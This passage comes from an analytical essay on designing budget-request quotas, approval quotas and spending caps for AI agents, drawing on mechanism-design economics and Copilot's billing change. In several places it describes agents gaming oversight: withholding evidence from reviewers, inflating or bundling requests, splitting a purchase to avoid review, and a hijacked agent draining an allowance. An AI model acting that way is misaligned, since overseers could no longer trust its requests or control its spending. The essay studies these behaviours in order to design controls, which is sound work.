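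Lost messages can also make the count wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the program in charge treats A as failed and refunds its share. B spends the refund, A's payment then goes through, and the workers have made three payments under a limit of two.

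Zhu and Wang keep a payment charged until there is reliable evidence that it succeeded or never happened, however long that takes. The same rule suits budget requests. If a sub-agent crashes after sending a request, the company should count the request as used until it confirms that the reviewer never received it. If the company wrongly counts a request as used, the agent loses one request, whereas restoring requests after a fixed wait would give the agent extra ones whenever the connection failed.

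They also prove that sub-agents that have lost contact with each other can't all keep spending from one shared amount without risking an overrun. Sub-agents that must keep working while disconnected therefore need their own shares in advance, and the company has to accept that one may run short while another has requests to spare.

It also matters who answers a sub-agent's request. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, the system reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and charges the sub-agent's purchases to both. Every request for review goes to a person, along with the chain of agents that led to it, so a parent agent can't approve requests from a sub-agent it started. A main agent could still be allowed to move money between its sub-agents without using a request, as long as the total stays within what the reviewer has already granted.

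### Matching the design to the task

Task length often determines whether a fixed or refilling allowance is the better choice, since an agent that works for only a few hours gains almost nothing from a daily refill. For longer tasks with clear stages, the choice depends more on whether a shortage of requests would do more harm early or late.

| Task | Suitable design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
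| A single task in which needs could arise at any point | Fixed quota for the whole task | An early problem can use up every request |
| A task whose last stage must not stop halfway, such as the database migration | Per-phase limit with one or two requests carrying over | The agent has to bundle if an early stage is unexpectedly hard |
| A project that the company may cancel after any stage | Per-phase limit with a check before each new stage | Each check takes reviewing time |
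| Continuous work with no end date, such as maintaining a website | Refilling allowance | A full allowance invites needless requests |
| Continuous work in which the agent reads untrusted text | Refilling allowance with a surcharge for repeated requests | A hijacked agent can drain the allowance |
| Several sub-agents working at once | One shared quota with a protected count | Every sub-agent needs a connection to the count |
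| Sub-agents that must work without a connection | Separate shares taken from one quota | One may run short while another has requests to spare |

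## Rationing approvals or total spending instead of requests

All of these schedules count requests. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, similarly counted its users' prompts until June 2026, when GitHub stopped because the count reflected the cost too poorly.

According to GitHub's documentation, each Copilot plan included a fixed number of "premium requests" a month. A prompt to an advanced model used at least one, and some models counted as 5 or 20. A session in which Copilot worked on a task by itself in the cloud used one, plus minutes of machine time that GitHub counted separately. GitHub now charges by the token. In announcing the change, GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost. Plan prices stayed the same, and a $10 plan includes $10 of usage. Users with annual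 plans keep the old count until their plan expires, but some models use more requests per prompt than before.

Copilot's quota limited prompts from people rather than requests from agents, and nobody reviewed the prompts. The quota gave users a reason to ask for more work in each prompt, but GitHub published no figures on whether they did. Its multipliers adjusted for the price of the model but not for the length of the work. A quota on budget requests similarly ignores the size of each request.

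A company could instead limit how many requests the reviewer approves, or how much the agent spends in total. Economists have studied both kinds of rule.

### Limiting how often each claim may be made

Suppose two managers must make two decisions together and disagree about both. The first manager cares twice as much about decision 1 as about decision 2, and the second cares twice as much about decision 2 as about decision 1. If they vote, both votes tie and a coin toss settles each one. Asking how strongly each manager feels doesn't help, because both would claim to feel strongly every time.

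*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) solves this by letting each manager claim a strong preference only once. Each manager then uses the claim on whichever of the two decisions matters more to them, and wins that decision. If winning is worth 2 points on the more important decision and 1 on the other, each manager gets 2 points instead of the 1.5 they could expect if both decisions were settled by coin toss.

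The general rule links many similar decisions and fixes how often a person may make each claim, to match how often that claim is expected to be true. If 30% of an agent's needs are urgent, the agent must call exactly 30% of them urgent. To exaggerate a minor need, it would have to understate an urgent one. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of linked decisions grows, people do best by being as truthful as the quota allows, and the chance of a wrong decision falls towards zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosened one bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

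The result holds only if the decisions are independent and the designer knows how often each claim should be true. The rule must also be meant to produce an efficient outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Jackson and Sonnenschein cite an earlier model by Townsend (1982) that is close to a request quota. Someone with an uncertain income may claim a bad year only a limited number of times. This works because income in the model is either high or low, so the person can't exaggerate the size of a claim.

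### Approving three requests out of ten

An *approval quota* fixes how many requests the reviewer approves. Suppose an agent makes ten requests of equal size, and the reviewer will approve exactly three. If the agent calls all ten urgent, the reviewer still approves only three and has to guess which matter most. The agent does better to identify those three itself.

If a reviewer must approve exactly three of ten requests, they have to reject three worthwhile ones when six deserve approval, and approve two poor ones when only one does.

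The table shows how often this happens when the agent ranks its requests honestly and each one has the same independent chance of being worthwhile.

| Requests | Chance that each is worthwhile | Share approved | Wrong decisions per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 11 |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 100 | 60% | 30% | 30 |

With more requests, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so the errors shrink in the first two rows but not in the last two, where the quota itself is wrong.

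In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) derive upper limits on both kinds of error. If a regulator sets a suitable prescription quota for a doctor with 100 patients, on average at most five patients get the wrong medication. If the doctor has many patients and the quota is one percentage point too low, fewer than 2% of patients do. They also prove that no rule without payments can give a better guarantee.

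Ball and Kattwinkel show that, even with very many decisions, no rule based only on the agent's reports can get the decisions right for every true share within a range, however narrow. So the company needs other evidence of the true share, such as audits of past requests.

Approving at most three requests, instead of exactly three, would let the reviewer refuse poor ones. But when only one request is worthwhile, the agent could again gain by exaggerating, because the reviewer might approve two more.

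### When the reviewer doesn't know what the agent wants

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) studies a decision-maker who depends on an adviser for evidence. The decision-maker first commits to a rule for turning evidence into decisions. The adviser then chooses how to investigate, for instance which tests to run, and the decision-maker sees both the method and the result. The decision-maker doesn't know which decisions the adviser favours or what other investigations the adviser could have done.

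The model assumes *partial alignment*, which means that the adviser's payoff is

v(*a*, ω) = u(*a*, ω) + b(*a*)

Here *a* is the decision and ω represents the facts. The adviser's payoff is the decision-maker's payoff, u, plus a bias, b, which can have any size or direction but depends only on the decision. This describes an agent that likes every approval equally, but not one that particularly wants money for wasteful work.

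Suppose half of an agent's requests are worthwhile and gain the company $12 each, while the other half lose it $8 each. The agent can supply either full evidence, which shows which requests are worthwhile, or no evidence. The table compares the company's average gain per request under two rules.

| Evidence | Approve whatever looks worthwhile | Approve 60% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $6.00 | $5.20 |
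| None | $2.00 | $1.20 |

The first rule gives the company more in both rows, but the agent decides which row applies by choosing whether to supply evidence. Without evidence, the average request still gains the company $2, so a reviewer following the first rule approves every request. An agent that values an approval at over $8 more than it is worth to the company will therefore supply no evidence, and the company gains only $2. Under the second rule, the agent gets the same number of approvals with or without evidence, so it has no reason to withhold evidence, and the company gains $5.20.

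The proof that this works for any bias takes one step. If the reviewer approves a share *q* of requests whatever the evidence, the agent's average bias payoff is

*q* × b(approve) + (1 − *q*) × b(refuse)

The agent can't change this amount, so it chooses the evidence that is best for the company.

Proving that no other rule beats the best quota is harder. Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by its largest possible *regret*, the gap between what the decision-maker gets and what they could have got if they had known the adviser's bias and options. To beat the best quota, a rule would have to approve different shares of requests for strong and weak evidence. But an adviser with a large enough bias towards the share for weak evidence would then withhold the strong evidence. The decision-maker would have to decide on the weak evidence, and the regret would be at least as large as under the best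 quota.

In the example, a 60% quota has the smallest worst-case regret. The quota is higher than the share of requests that are worthwhile, which is 50%, because refusing a good request costs more than approving a bad one. With this quota, regret is at most 94 cents per request, even if the agent can supply only partial evidence, compared with up to $4 under the first rule.

If the agent's bias can also depend on the facts, a quota is still the best rule, but the share of requests approved must suit the weakest evidence. In this example, the reviewer would approve everything regardless of the agent's evidence and gain $2 per request.

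Bergemann and colleagues apply their result to AI agents and give the example of approving 5% of flagged transactions. They argue that a company can log an agent's instructions, tools and sources, so the reviewer can know how the agent investigated. They also assume that the agent can't alter the results. For a budget request, the test output and spending records should therefore go straight to the reviewer.

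### What an approval quota leaves to the agent

These quotas constrain the reviewer's decisions, while a request quota limits only how often the agent asks. The models also assume a fixed number of decisions, but an agent asking for budget can change the number and size of its requests, so it can get around an approval quota in ways the models rule out.

If the reviewer approves 30% of requests, an agent with three real needs can add seven pointless requests so that all three real ones are approved. Fixing the number of approvals at three removes that incentive. But the agent can still send twenty requests to see which three succeed, and the reviewer has to read them all. An approval quota saves the reviewer time only if the company also limits requests.

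Limiting approvals restricts how often an agent can persuade a reviewer to approve an unjustified request. With a limit of three approvals, at most three such requests can succeed, however often the agent tries. A request quota of three gives the same protection, but honest requests count against it even when the reviewer refuses them.

An approval quota doesn't limit the size of each request, so an agent allowed three approvals has the same reason to inflate and bundle its requests as an agent allowed three requests. To prevent this, the company also has to fix the amounts, for instance by allowing one grant of $20 and two of $10.

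The agent may also save an approval for a need too minor to justify the cost. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) gives an example with two rounds. Suppose an approval costs the company $2.25 and is worth $3 if the agent's need is important but $1 if it is minor. Today's need is equally likely to be important or minor, and tomorrow's has a 60% chance of being the same kind.

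If the agent has one approval for the two days and today's need is important, it uses the approval today, and the company gains 75 cents. If today's need is minor, the agent saves the approval for tomorrow, when it will be worth $1.80 on average, and the company loses 45 cents. The average gain is 15 cents.

The company does better if an agent that passes up today's approval has only a 56% chance of getting one tomorrow. That chance is just high enough to stop the agent from spending today's approval on a minor need, and it raises the average gain to 25 cents. If needs stay the same 80% of the time, letting the agent save a full approval would lose the company money on average, but the 56% chance would still gain it 7 cents. An agent with a run of minor needs should therefore not be able to save all its approvals at full value.

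### Fixing each amount or only the total

A company can fix the size of each grant in advance or fix only the total. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) compares such rules for someone who delegates several decisions to an agent with unknown preferences. For example, a school can tell a teacher how many of each grade to give, or fix only the average grade.

Suppose an agent has three needs, and each is equally likely to warrant any amount from $0 to $100. A reviewer who knows nothing more would grant $50 for each. The reviewer could instead fix a list of three grants and let the agent decide which need gets which. The best list is $25, $50 and $75 if the agent sees all three needs at the start, and about $30, $50 and $70 if they arise one at a time. Under a limit on total spending, the agent divides $150 among the needs as it likes.

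Frankel measures the harm of a wrong grant by the square of its distance from the right amount. The table shows what share of the possible improvement over three equal grants each rule achieves.

| Rule | All needs known at the start | Needs arise one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of three grants | 50% | 30.5% |
| Fixed total of $150 | 67% | 38.9% |

The fixed total does better because the agent can match each grant more closely to the need. It is safe if the agent wants the same extra amount for every need. Let θ be the right amount for a need, *a* the grant, and λ the extra that the agent wants. The agent's payoff from that grant is

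−(*a* − θ − λ)² = −(*a* − θ)² + 2λ*a* − 2λθ − λ²

The first term on the right is the company's own payoff, and the last two don't depend on the grant. The remaining term, 2λ*a*, adds up to 2λ × $150 over the three needs however the agent divides the money, so the agent divides it as the company would.

A fixed total works badly if the agent tends to spread money too evenly or put nearly all of it into one need. A fixed list of grants prevents both, because the agent can only choose which need gets which grant.

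Squared distance is the same for a grant that is $20 too large as for one that is $20 too small, so the percentages understate the harm if a shortfall leaves a task unfinished.

### A cap on total spending

The agent has to spend Frankel's fixed total in full, even if the three needs warrant only $60. A company would normally set a ceiling and let the agent spend less. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that a ceiling can be the best rule when the agent always wants to overspend by the same amount, and that it comes close to the ideal outcome when there are many independent decisions.

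To cover most tasks, a cap on spending per task has to be well above the average cost. If the company capped the three needs at $150 in total, half of all such tasks would run short. Covering 95% of them would take a cap of about $233. An agent gains nothing by asking for more than the cap, but one that needs only $100 can still ask for $133 more than it needs.

A total cap also can't adapt to unforeseen costs. If a fourth need of the same kind comes up, the share of tasks that run short rises from 5% to 29%. The agent could have added the new need to its next request under a request quota, but under a total cap it has to ask for an exception, and the company again has to decide how many exceptions to consider.

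An agent has less reason to bundle needs under a total cap if it can ask as often as it likes, since it no longer has to save requests. It can still attach a weakly justified need to a strong one, but it is less likely to do so if it expects to run short, because the weak need would use up money it might want later.

A cap shared by many users or agents can be lower than the sum of separate caps. Under GitHub's new billing, a company's users can draw on one pool of credits, so others can use the credits one person doesn't need. One heavy user could empty the pool, but GitHub also lets administrators set budgets for individual users and departments. When the pool runs out, the company can pay for more usage or stop further usage.

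### A spending account with reviews for large needs

A company can also give the agent a modest total to spend freely and review only its largest needs. Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, finds that under certain conditions this is the best arrangement for a division manager who likes to spend and knows more about possible projects than headquarters does. In the model, headquarters can audit a project at a fixed cost to learn its true quality.

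The manager gets a spending account, in dollars, that refills over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without any review. For a project above a set size, the manager can ask headquarters for an audit. If the project deserves the money, headquarters pays the whole cost and leaves the account untouched. If it doesn't, headquarters punishes the manager.

The account discourages waste because money spent today isn't available tomorrow. Headquarters doesn't need this deterrent for a project it audits, since the audit shows whether the project is worthwhile. The threshold exists because an audit costs the same for any project, while paying from the account distorts the manager's later decisions more as the project gets larger. Headquarters should therefore audit a large project even when the account could cover it.

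Reviewing only the needs above a threshold can avoid most of the reviewing while still checking much of the spending. Suppose an agent's needs cost $20 on average and follow an exponential distribution, and the reviewer looks only at those above $40. The reviewer sees 14% of the needs, which account for 41% of the spending. In the database migration, a threshold of $180 would send the $200 of compute to the reviewer but let the agent buy the $150 address file from its account, even though a reviewer might have refused it.

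An agent could avoid a review by splitting the $200 purchase into two of $100, but the money would then come out of its own account. An approved request would leave the balance unchanged, so an agent with a good case does better to ask. An agent with a poor case may still split the purchase, but it can't spend more than the account holds.
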